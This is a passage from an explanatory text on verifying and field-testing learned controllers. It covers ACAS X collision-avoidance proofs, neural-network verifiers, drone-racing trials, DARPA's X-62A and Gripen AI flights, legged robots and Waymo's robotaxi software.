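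The theorem also assumes that every robot runs the same controller and knows its neighbours' positions and velocities. Suppose two cars approach head-on at 20 metres per second, and each can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Their approach speed is 40 metres per second and their combined braking is 10 metres per second squared, so the formula gives a gap of 80 metres, which is enough because each car stops in 40. If a human drives one of the cars and doesn't brake, the cars collide after 2.3 seconds at a closing speed of 28 metres per second.

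## Formal verification of a finished policy: aircraft collision avoidance

A safety filter compensates for a policy that nobody has proved safe. Engineers can also check a finished policy directly. Formal verification checks mathematically that a system meets a written specification for every input in a stated range. The check does not depend on how the policy was designed. Aircraft collision avoidance is a well-documented case because the basic specification is short (two aircraft must not come too close) and the policy comes from an MDP.

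Large passenger aircraft must carry TCAS, a system from the 1970s that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is dangerously near. It has prevented several collisions, but in 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after both had received TCAS instructions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later began a complete redesign called ACAS X.

### A policy computed from a known model

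*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes how the new system works. The state includes the relative position of the two aircraft, their speeds and the advisory currently on display. The action is one of 16 vertical advisories, such as "do not climb" or "clear of conflict", the latter of which requires no response from the pilot. The transition probabilities come from a model of how often aircraft climb, descend or turn, with and without an advisory. A near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a large negative score, and each advisory has a small negative score because it disrupts the flight.

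The designers wrote down the probabilities, so the computer could use dynamic programming on a grid of states instead of trial and error. At each grid point, it calculated the expected score of every action from the scores of the states that might follow. In flight, the system interpolates between neighbouring grid points, applies some further rules and picks the action with the best score, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021).

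Suppose the system loses 10,000 points for a collision and 1 point for issuing an advisory. If the collision risk is 1 in 5,000 without an advisory and 1 in 50,000 with one, the expected score is −2 without the advisory and −1.2 with it, so the system issues the advisory. If both risks are ten times smaller, the expected scores are −0.2 and −1.02, so the system does not issue one. The policy therefore allows a small risk of collision by design.

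This makes the policy unusually easy to inspect. Anyone who disagrees with an advisory can look up the scores behind it and trace them to a probability or a penalty. A network trained with PPO would spread the same information over thousands of weights. But the table is far too large for people to read in full, and optimising an average doesn't prove that any particular advisory is safe.

### Checking 649 billion cases

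According to *Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Dynamics* (2017), independent verification began in 2013, while the design could still change. Jeannin and colleagues first worked out a *safe region* for each advisory, the set of positions and speeds from which obeying the advisory always avoids a collision.

For example, an aircraft in level flight might be advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, while another aircraft approaches head-on at the same height. If the pilot reacts at once and accelerates upwards at a quarter of $g$, the aircraft reaches the required climb rate after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet. It gains the remaining 61 of the required 100 feet in another 2.4 seconds. At a closing speed of 800 feet per second, the advisory is therefore safe only if the other aircraft is more than about 4,950 feet away. A pilot who takes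 3 seconds to react needs at least another 2,400 feet.

The team then used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to establish a statement of this form:

$$\text{start}\wedge C\ \rightarrow\ \bigl[\bigl((\text{keep advisory}\,\cup\,\text{new advisory meeting } C);\ \text{motion}\bigr)^*\bigr]\ \text{no collision}$$

Here $C$ is the condition that the aircraft are in the advisory's safe region, $\cup$ means a choice, and the star means any number of repetitions. The square brackets mean that "no collision" holds after every possible run, including every way of obeying the advisory. The theorem covers continuous flight paths and doesn't depend on the score table.

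Finally, a computer compared the table with the safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. Assuming a 3-second reaction time, it found about 15 billion points, or 2.3%, where the table's choice lay outside the safe region although a provably safe alternative existed. The other 97.7% includes points where no advisory was provably safe, so it isn't the share of safe states.

In one counterexample, two aircraft were 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second. The lower one was climbing and the upper one descending, each at 3,000 feet per minute. Without an advisory, they would have passed with about 1,000 feet between them vertically. The table advised the lower aircraft not to climb, so it levelled off, and about 20 seconds later the two were 67 feet apart. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers began improving.

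In another counterexample, the system gave no advice at first, although an intruder 1,000 feet above and only 150 feet away horizontally was descending. If the pilot below climbed for one second before the system issued any advice, even its strongest available advice left the aircraft 99.84 feet apart vertically, about two inches under the 100-foot minimum. A formal check counts this as a failure just like the first case, so someone still has to judge which counterexamples matter.

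The 2.3% isn't a collision rate either, because the grid has more points where danger is greater and the analysis assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, although ACAS X would often correct it later. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues extended the proofs to subsequent advisories in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016). In other ways the analysis is too optimistic, because it assumes that the system knows positions and speeds perfectly and that the intruder flies in a straight line. The comparison also covers only the grid points. Between them, interpolation can select an advisory that isn't the best choice at any neighbouring point.

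Cleaveland and colleagues dropped the straight-line assumption by treating the encounter as a game. They proved that from certain regions the pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whatever the intruder does, provided the intruder's acceleration stays within a known limit that the pilot's aircraft can overcome. No such theorem is possible against a strictly more agile intruder.

Simulation covered much of what the proofs left out. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that earlier certification work for the ACAS X family included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If a test of that size produced no collisions, the collision rate would be below about 2 per million encounters at the 95% confidence level, provided that the simulated encounters resembled real ones. This is an estimate of average risk, which can't be obtained from the safe regions. But a random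 sample can easily miss a rare fault, whereas the grid check can find it and provide a test case for the simulator. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) also applied probabilistic verification to tasks agreed with the ACAS X team, to go beyond simulation.

### From a table to neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises weak turns of 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns of 3 degrees per second, to the left or right. Its table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a problem for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to replace the table. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

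Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It takes five numbers as input (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and produces a score for each of the five possible advisories. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 units, arranged in six layers between the input and the output. Each unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of the previous layer's values and outputs $\max(0,z)$, a function called a *ReLU*.

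A network gives up some of the table's openness. Its weights don't correspond to particular encounters, and it may behave strangely between the points where anyone has tested it. Katz and colleagues built a solver, Reluplex, to prove statements about all inputs in a region. It searches for a counterexample:

1. It writes the network's weighted sums as linear equations and adds the condition that the property fails.
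2. It uses the simplex method, a standard technique for linear problems, to find values that fit, while temporarily allowing some ReLUs to have the wrong output.
3. It repairs the wrong ReLUs one at a time, which may disturb other values that then need fixing.
4. If the same ReLU needs five repairs, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with $z$ positive and one with $z$ negative.

If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, they are a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds. The general problem is NP-complete, and in the worst case the solver must check $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. In practice, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

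The team tested ten properties. They proved for 42 of the networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead. Another property requires a low score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in a total of 110 hours and timed out on the other four.

It also found two kinds of failure. In one network, an input produced advice that differed from the table's, and the developers planned to retrain that network. In 35 networks, "clear of conflict" could be the worst-scoring advice even for a distant, slow intruder. The team later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so the fault was in the specification.

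### What current verifiers can handle

Most leading tools now calculate bounds on each unit's output and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. For example, a tiny network might output $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$, where $x$ lies between −1 and 1. Each term is at most 1, so a simple bound on the output is 2, which is too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5. If the tool splits the range at $x=0$, one of the terms is zero in each half, and the bound falls to 1. Graphics processors can calculate such bounds for thousands of cases at once.

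Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions in the latest annual competition, held in July 2026. The tools had 116 seconds for each question, and the results were 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The table gives the best result on several sets of questions.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Questions settled |
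|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting wear in aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Small image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 152 of 180 |
| Larger image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Image generators joined to a distance estimator | 500,000–68 million | 20 of 21 |

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. Size is a poor guide to difficulty because the questions differ. The 68-million-parameter networks have only five inputs, and some questions about the largest classifier allow only one pixel to change. The best tool settled 38 of 60 questions chosen partly for their difficulty.

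A verifier can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network. Checking a claim that no counterexample exists takes a proof that a separate program can read, which the organisers hope to require eventually.

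### Rounding errors

Proofs about neural networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Rounding can make a result depend on the order of operations. In double precision, adding 1 to $2^{53}$ and then subtracting $2^{53}$ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Hardware that does many additions in parallel may change their order between runs, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

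Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can correctly bound a network's output in exact arithmetic and still fail to bound the output of the deployed network. This matters for ACAS Xu when two advisories have almost equal scores, because a tiny rounding error can change which one is selected. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the aircraft's computer still rounds.

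Rounding in the verifier itself can also produce wrong answers. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed and monitored the accumulated error, but its developers acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Rounding also affects how competition organisers check counterexamples, so they now run each one on a fixed software version and separately categorise those that work only within a tolerance of 0.0001.

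For an ordinary network, a sensible remedy is to prove each property with a margin larger than any rounding error the deployed computer could make. This requires a bound on the error that holds for every order in which the hardware might add the numbers. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of digits after the point, makes this bound easier to obtain.

### From one answer to a whole flight

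All ten Reluplex properties concern a single output from a network at one moment. Suppose an intruder is straight ahead and the network's advice alternates between left and right every second. Either turn would avoid the collision if the aircraft kept to it, and no output is "clear of conflict", but the aircraft flies almost straight into the intruder. Katz and colleagues did not show that following the networks' advice avoids collisions, and left that to future work.

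Such a proof has to include the motion of the aircraft. One approach is to find a function $V$ that marks a control-invariant set, as a barrier function does, and prove that for every state $x$ in the range

$$V(x)\ge0\ \Rightarrow\ x\text{ is allowed and } V\bigl(f(x,\pi(x))\bigr)\ge0$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $f$ gives the next state. If the system starts with $V\ge0$, it then stays safe at every later step. This turns a question about unlimited time into a question about one step, which a network verifier can answer if $V$, $f$ and $\pi$ are joined into a single network.

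The 2026 competition included 12 questions of this type, about systems with two to six state variables. Three tools settled them all, proving six certificates and refuting six. The joined networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. In another set of questions, about the stability of a simulated drone, $f$ was itself a neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion. Such a proof covers the approximation, and any difference between the approximation and the real drone needs a separate argument.

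### Camera images

For ACAS Xu, "the intruder is close and directly ahead" is a range of distances and angles. No one can write "a pedestrian is stepping into the road" as a similar range of pixel values, because the same pedestrian produces completely different values in rain or at dusk, and a small change in the values can hide a pedestrian who is far away.

The usual substitute is *local robustness*. The verifier takes one labelled image and proves that the network's answer stays the same if every pixel changes by at most a small amount. This doesn't prove that the original answer was right, and it covers only images close to the ones tested. The ranges are often tiny. One set of competition problems, intended for indoor robots, covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

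Even this limited guarantee is hard to obtain. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained for robustness that classifies 83.5% of small test images correctly. A leading verifier could certify only 66% of the images when each colour value might shift by 2 steps out of 255. A similar network trained to withstand shifts of 8 steps classified 57% correctly, and the verifier could certify 35%.

Another approach adds a second network that generates images. In a competition problem based on a taxiing aircraft, the generator receives the aircraft's sideways position and heading error, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. It produces a camera image, which the controller uses to steer. Since the combined network has only these four inputs, engineers can again write the specification in terms of position and heading. But the proof covers only images that the generator can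 produce, which may not include a worn centre line or low sun on wet tarmac.

The ACAS X method carries over best to vehicles that separate perception from decisions. Engineers can define safe regions in terms of positions and speeds, then check the decision rule against those regions. The cameras and other sensors need a separate guarantee, as they do with a safety filter.

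## Trials on drones, fighter aircraft and legged robots

Proofs and benchmark scores describe a model of a machine. Running a learned policy on the machine itself also tests what the model leaves out, such as a loose cable or the wind from another drone's propellers. These trials are expensive, so engineers run few of them, which limits what anyone can conclude from the results.

### Training against a league

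Geles and colleagues flew racing drones against the Swiss champion Marvin Schaepper. Each drone weighs 220 grams and reaches 22 metres per second. The 75-metre circuit has seven gates, each 1.5 metres wide. Fifty times a second, the policy receives the drone's own position, velocity and orientation, the corners of the next two gates, and the relative position and velocity of every rival. It then sets the drone's total thrust and rotation rates.

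Drones that had trained only with one another flew badly against other opponents, because they had settled on one of many possible equilibria. Geles and colleagues trained their policy against a *league* of opponents instead. One drone learns while its rivals' policies stay fixed. Three-quarters of the time, the rivals are earlier versions of the learner, with recent versions appearing more often than old ones. The rest of the time, they come from a pool of 20 other policies. Four of these ignore rivals and fly for the fastest lap, and the other 16 come from drones that trained together in groups of four. This mix exposes the learner to reckless flying and to several racing lines.

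The task gets harder during training. At first the rivals are invisible and the learner can fly through them, and the gates are twice their real size. Later the rivals become solid and the gates shrink. The simulator also varies each drone's thrust, drag and inertia by up to 10% and its mass by up to 5%. It delays commands by up to 40 milliseconds, during which a drone at top speed covers almost 90 centimetres.

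When drones fly close together, *downwash*, the air that a drone's propellers push downwards, disturbs any drone below. The team simulated downwash as a stream of particles, then tested the effect of including it in training by flying two real drones in circles, one half a metre above the other. Lower drones whose policy had trained with downwash sped up to get clear of the disturbed air. Those trained without it tended to stay behind, and their altitude varied more.

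Training took 200 million steps, equivalent to 46 days of flying, and about 27 hours on one graphics processor. The 27 hours do not include training the 20 policies in the pool.

### The simulated races

Geles and colleagues compared five training methods by running 64,000 simulated races, each with four drones whose policies were drawn from a mixed pool. Policies trained alone were the fastest, with an average lap of 4.93 seconds, and won most often, but they failed to finish most of their races. League-trained policies averaged 4.96 seconds and had the highest completion rate. Policies trained only against earlier versions of themselves averaged 5.06 seconds and completed about 80% of their races.

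Most crashes were collisions with other drones, except for one league-trained policy that hit gates more often than drones. That policy received its rivals' data as one long list, padded with zeros when there were fewer rivals. The main version first passes the data through a small network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the rivals, so part of the safety improvement came from the design of the network.

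The team also raced each policy against copies of itself. The solo-trained and group-trained policies did worst with four drones. The solo-trained ones had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate, and the group-trained ones completed about 60% of races, while league-trained policies completed about 90%. Averaged over races with one to eight drones, the league-trained policies crashed 23% of the time and the solo-trained ones 78%.

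With eight drones, however, the league-trained policies' completion rate fell to 56%. They had never trained with more than four, and their reliability against three rivals evidently did not carry over to denser traffic. They still did better than the other methods.

### Racing a champion

The team moved the policy from the simulator to the real drones without further training. "Completed" in this table is the average share of a three-lap race's 21 gate passages that a pilot made before crashing.

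| Race | Pilot | Flights | Completed | Best three-lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Policy | 13 | 100% | 16.065 s |
| Alone | Schaepper | 10 | 100% | 17.109 s |
| Two learned drones | Policy | 6 | 100% | 16.308 s |
| Three learned drones | Policy | 9 | 100% | 16.167 s |
| Four learned drones | Policy | 12 | 91% | 16.811 s |
| One learned drone against Schaepper | Policy | 5 | 100% | 16.280 s |
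| | Schaepper | 5 | 53% | 17.087 s |
| Three learned drones against Schaepper | Policy | 12 | 92% | 16.639 s |
| | Schaepper | 4 | 58% | 25.776 s |

One race with four drones counts as four flights, so there were fewer races than flights. There were only three races with four learned drones and nine against Schaepper.

The completion figure also doesn't show that at least two of the 12 flights in the four-drone races must have ended in a crash. The drones missed 23 of 252 gate passages, and one crash can account for at most 21, the number in a single flight.

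Schaepper and a learned drone touched once in mid-air in the five one-on-one races. Schaepper touched none of the learned drones in the four races against three of them, but four races are too few to rule out contact in up to 53% of races at the 95% confidence level. In one of these four races, two learned drones collided with each other, which let Schaepper finish second.

The policy's speed advantage seems to come almost entirely from the start. In solo flights, its best first lap was 1.09 seconds faster than Schaepper's, and its best full race was 1.04 seconds faster. Once both were at speed, their best single laps were 5.10 and 5.19 seconds. The drones under learned control started from a hover, while Schaepper preferred to take off from a stand.

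Schaepper said that falling behind early pushes a human pilot into riskier lines, and the recorded flights fit this, since he was usually chasing when he crashed. The learned drones kept the same margins whether they were ahead or behind, but they also had much better information. A system of 42 cameras around the hall measured every drone's position and velocity up to 400 times a second, so a learned drone had data on a rival even when the rival was directly behind it. Schaepper had only the view from his drone's forward camera. The races therefore don't show whether the learned drones kept their margins because of better judgement or better sensing.

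### Practice or constraints

Geles and colleagues conclude that the path to robots that can safely share space with people lies "not in isolated safety constraints" but in training with many other agents. Their results strongly support the value of varied opponents, but they don't support the comparison with constraints, because none of the five methods tested used a constraint such as a cost budget or a safety filter.

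The reward also contained explicit safety terms. A drone lost points for coming within 20 centimetres of another, and more for hitting it. These penalties are small. At 15 metres per second, a drone earns about 0.3 points per step for progress round the track, and a collision with another drone costs about 1.15 points. But a collision usually ends the run as well. With the team's discount factor of 0.985, the progress it forfeits is worth about

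$$\frac{0.3}{1-0.985}=20\ \text{points}$$

So the main reason to avoid a crash is that the drone can't earn any reward afterwards, which is also true of a drone that trains alone. The league adds enough different situations in which a rival causes the crash.

The team chose the weight on the closeness penalty by trial. Raising it made the drones less likely to crash but slower. They picked a value at which the drones completed just over 89% of four-drone races in simulation. With a constrained method, they could have set an acceptable crash rate and let the algorithm search for the weight. That wouldn't guarantee the crash rate of a neural network either, but it would make the chosen trade-off between speed and safety explicit.

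The robots that Guo and colleagues trained in groups of three stayed almost entirely safe in groups of 21, because a fixed controller enforced the gaps between them. In contrast, the completion rate of Geles's drones fell by over a third when their number rose from four to eight. The tasks are very different, since Guo's robots cooperated in simulation and could slow down, while racing drones compete for narrow gates at high speed. A filter strict enough to rule out collisions would probably slow a racing drone a lot, but it should matter less for a delivery drone, which doesn't need to fly 20 centimetres from its neighbour.

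Engineers can combine practice against varied opponents, which reduces how often a policy gets into trouble, with a filter, which limits what happens when it does. Geles and colleagues also examined the trained critic, the network that predicts future reward. It predicted low reward in the space just ahead of each rival, where the rival was about to be, which suggests that the policy anticipates collisions. Examining the critic may help engineers find out why a policy failed, but it does not put an upper bound on how often the policy will fail.

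### Flying by camera

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that races without outside help, carrying a single camera and an *inertial measurement unit* (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation. The team from Delft University of Technology entered it in a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The hall had no tracking system, and the organisers didn't allow the teams to measure the track precisely.

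The drone estimates its position from the gates. A neural network marks the gate in each image, and software finds the corners and compares them with a map of the track. A filter combines the result with the IMU's readings. The drone takes 90 images a second, and at its top speed of 28 metres per second it flies 31 centimetres between images. A second network, which has only three layers of 64 units and was trained with PPO in simulation, turns the estimated state directly into commands for the four motors 500 times a second.

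The Delft drone won the time trial and a knockout tournament in which it raced three human world champions, one after another. It flew its fastest run, 16.56 seconds, in the tournament. The published results give no finishing times for the three champions, and none for the drone in the final.

A drone that Bahnam and colleagues had trained to fly on an empty track came third in a race among four autonomous drones. It was much faster than its slowest rivals and had to overtake them, but it could not detect other drones and flew into one. The winning lap times had not revealed this weakness.

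### What the simulator predicted

The Delft team trained several policies, from cautious to aggressive, and flew each in 100 simulated runs, randomly changing all the drone's physical properties by up to 30% in every run. The average simulated times closely matched the real ones. On the fastest real lap, the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes went outside the 30% range, but the drone still flew well.

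The simulated crash rates predicted real performance less well. Every policy succeeded in about 90% of its simulated runs, but M17, which won the time trial, succeeded in five of its seven real flights. Seven flights are too few to prove a difference, since a policy with a 10% crash rate would crash at least twice in seven flights about 15% of the time. The causes of the crashes are more informative, because the simulator didn't include them.

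Both of M17's crashes began with the IMU, which can measure up to 16 g. Hard turns combined with vibration exceeded that limit, so the readings became wildly wrong and the drone lost track of its position. The team changed the software to compare each reading with the acceleration predicted by their model of the drone, and to use the prediction when the two differed too much. M17 had crashed in two of its four flights before the change, and it completed all three afterwards. That is encouraging but weak evidence by itself, since a drone that crashed half the time would still have a one in eight chance of completing three flights in a row. The team also replayed the data from the failed flights, and the new software tracked the drone correctly up to the crash.

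A camera cable caused the other notable failures. It bent during hard acceleration and touched other electronics, and the interference spoiled between 8% and 75% of the images over ten flights. The drone could complete the course with half its images corrupted, because the software discarded corners that didn't fit its predictions. Two flights ended in crashes. The camera failed completely in one, and in the other three-quarters of the images were bad and the drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable one before it hit a gate.

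The most reliable policy, M23, succeeded in 38 of 43 real flights (88%), close to its 90% success rate in simulation. But most of the real failures came from hardware faults or unfinished work on the system, which the simulator didn't model, so the close match is a poor basis for predicting future flights.

Lap times should carry over from simulation to real flight better than crash rates, because they depend mostly on thrust, drag and mass, which engineers can measure and vary in a simulator. Crashes often depend on rare events that nobody thought to simulate, such as a loose cable, and varying the thrust does not account for them. Robust MDPs have the same limit when their uncertainty set does not include the real system's dynamics.

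Geles's four-drone races fit this explanation. The policy completed about 90% in simulation and 91% in reality, and motion capture had removed most of the sensing errors that affected the Delft drone. The close agreement may be luck, though, because there were only three real races.

A safety engineer needs to know a vehicle's crash rate, but a team that finds its simulator accurate on speed and comfort has learned little about how accurately it predicts collisions.

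### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019. It chose the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, to test whether pilots can trust software in a dangerous task. In August 2020, eight teams competed in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a tournament of simulated dogfights.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the program that came second in the trials. Three learned policies could each fly the whole fight, in styles ranging from cautious to aggressive, and a fourth policy selected one of them ten times a second. An aircraft damaged its opponent by pointing its nose at it from between 500 and 3,000 feet away, with the most damage at the shortest range. An aircraft lost if it ran out of health or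 dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet.

The program won all five fights against a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, often with aggressive head-on shots. Five straight wins are compatible with a true win rate as low as 55%, at the 95% confidence level. The program had lost 57 of 300 test fights against three other programs.

The contest also gave the software advantages it wouldn't have in the air. The simulator reported both aircraft's positions, speeds and angles without sensor noise. According to Defense News, DARPA's agents had not yet learned to follow the rules for combat training or safety rules, including those that stop a pilot from breaking the aircraft. A pilot who doesn't risk a collision or a cracked wing can take shots that a real one can't. The contest therefore tested fighting skill in a simulator and provided almost no evidence about safety.

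DARPA had planned to test the software on smaller aircraft next, but went directly to the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later carried the Guardrails filter. Four organisations flew different agents against simulated opponents over several days in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The programme's manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not describe or quantify the differences, so outsiders can't compare this gap with the one the Delft team measured.

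*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the developers added limits on the load the aircraft could bear before the live flights. It says the agents flew billions of simulated engagements and received rewards for good decisions, which is consistent with RL. The officers in charge moved to real flights only when the simulations were routinely safe.

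In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot for two weeks. It began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to attacks in which the two aircraft flew nose to nose. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that they came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the speed at which they approached each other, they were 1.1 seconds from a collision on a direct course. (Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the speed as Mach 2.)

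Two pilots sat in the X-62A and could disconnect the software at any time, but they didn't have to during the dogfights. The Air Force and DARPA declined to say how often the software won, citing classification. They said the purpose was to show that they could test such agents safely.

The test flights don't give a reliable failure rate, because the system kept changing. Kohler counts 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023. If the same system had flown every time without a takeover, the rate of takeovers would be below 13% per flight, at the 95% confidence level. But the teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight, and the pilots switched between agents in the air. Engineers sometimes uploaded new software after take-off. The sources also disagree on whether the 21 flights include the dogfights or came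 before them.

The flights show that a test organisation can put learned software in control of a fighter, change it quickly and avoid an accident, provided that trained pilots supervise it. This is useful evidence about the test process, but much weaker evidence about how any one of the policies would behave without a pilot on board.

The flights continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the aircraft that May. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, describes it manoeuvring at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of a crewed jet. Kendall's willingness to fly in it is a sign of confidence, but a single flight adds almost no statistical evidence.

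### The Gripen and the flights of 2026

The German defence company Helsing trained an agent called Centaur by self-play RL and flew it on a Saab Gripen E over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025. Helsing (2025) says that Centaur can gather decades of simulated experience in 24 hours, and that the project took less than six months from the first plans to the flights.

A second Gripen with a human pilot played the opponent. Centaur used data from the aircraft's own sensors to manoeuvre and to tell the pilot when to fire. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. Helsing says the agent showed "human-level capabilities" in controlling the aircraft, but published no scores or comparison with human pilots to support this.

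The scenarios were beyond visual range, where aircraft fight with missiles and sensors at long distances. The software must plan further ahead than in a dogfight and work with less certain information. But the aircraft are much less likely to collide, so a successful flight provides little evidence about collision avoidance.

Saab has since developed its own AI agents. *Saab unveils its AIFPA, working with its own AI agents* (Felstead, 2026) reports that they have flown on the Gripen E since 2025. *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026) reports that one controlled the aircraft in long-range combat scenarios. The agents may not all rely on RL, because *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E* (Kolibowski, 2026) mentions only "various AI techniques".

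The most important recent change in US trials is in sensing. During tests in April 2026, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards another aircraft, which *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) identifies as a T-38 training jet. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 interceptions over eight flights, but a success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. The flights were still a much harder test of sensing than the 2020 tournament, in which every agent received its opponent's exact position.

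Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that while the Air Force was integrating an agent from an outside supplier, it ran a parallel set of flights to test improved safety rules. These rules stop an autonomous agent from breaking limits its operators have set. A separate layer of rules is especially useful with an outside supplier's agent, since the people flying the aircraft may not know how the supplier trained its software.

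DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown an F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The jet is one of several standard fleet F-16s fitted with a new kit that connects the AI to the flight controls and sensors. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. With several such aircraft, DARPA can run far more flights than it could with the X-62A alone, including flights with more than one autonomous jet.

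Even so, James Valpiani, who managed the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about whether combat AI will perform well and deserve trust in a real war. No published result from any of these programmes gives a failure rate for a fixed policy together with the flight conditions and the number of flights. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold tactics and scores, but it also means that outsiders can't use the flights as evidence for other aircraft.

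### Robots that can fall over

Legged robots have moved further beyond the laboratory than drones or fighter aircraft, but with the least formal evidence. Geles and colleagues list walking robots that cross difficult terrain among the successes of learned policies, and describe single-agent systems as having matured into practical use. Boston Dynamics added RL to the walking controller of Spot, its four-legged robot, in 2024. ANYbotics uses RL in ANYmal, its industrial inspection robot, and the Chinese manufacturer Unitree publishes code for training its robots with RL.

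These examples show that some commercial robots use RL to walk, but not what share of the robots sold in 2026 depend on it. That share is also hard to define. In Spot, for instance, the learned policy chooses settings for a conventional controller, which then plans the movements. This could fairly count as either RL locomotion or a conventional controller with a learned part.

RL suits walking because feet slip, sink and catch on things, and it is hard to write equations for every surface. A simulator can also generate millions of varied slopes and steps, and each attempt lasts only seconds.

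But the limited damage from a failure probably matters just as much. If a 30-kilogram robot stumbles and its body drops half a metre, the fall releases about 150 joules. A 1,500-kilogram car at 50 km/h carries about 145,000 joules, roughly a thousand times as much. The robot may break a leg or a sensor, but if nobody is underneath it, the owner can repair it and keep using it.

The amount of evidence a manufacturer needs depends on the failure rate it claims. To support a claim of fewer than one fall in 10 kilometres, at the 95% confidence level, a robot has to walk about 30 kilometres without falling, which an engineer can test in a day or two. A claim of fewer than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres requires 300 million kilometres without one. There is little demand for a theorem about a failure rate that engineers can measure directly in tests.

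A legged robot on level ground also has an easy backup, which is to stop and lie down, and it will then stay safe indefinitely. These resting states form a control-invariant set, which engineers have to construct for an aircraft. Even a failed step usually ends with the robot at rest, whereas a fighter that loses control has no comparable safe state within reach.

Both advantages depend on where the robot works. Lying down on a staircase may start a longer fall, and a fall near a child is itself dangerous. Most two-legged robots also have to keep balancing to stay upright, so cutting the power, the usual emergency stop for a machine, makes them collapse. A record of harmless falls in empty corridors is therefore poor evidence that a taller, heavier robot would be safe carrying loads among people.

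## Robotaxi fleets in service

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers through city traffic with nobody at the wheel, and their driving software is trained partly with RL. RL is therefore already in safety-critical use. The fleet's record does not by itself show that RL is safe, because a robotaxi contains much more than a policy trained with RL.

### Where RL comes in

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a blog post from December 2025, describes three programs. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator creates traffic for it to practise in, and the Critic grades how it drives. (The Critic looks for things like broken traffic laws and uncomfortable braking. It isn't the network that PPO trains to predict future reward, although engineers call that a critic too.)

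All three come from one large neural network, the Waymo Foundation Model. Its first part quickly combines data from cameras, lidar and radar into a description of the objects around the car. A second, slower part is a vision-language model, a network that interprets images using general knowledge learned from text. It handles unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane. A decoder then uses the output of both parts to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car.

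The full network is too big to run in a car. Engineers adapt it into a large "teacher" for each of the three jobs, then train a smaller "student" to reproduce what the teacher does.

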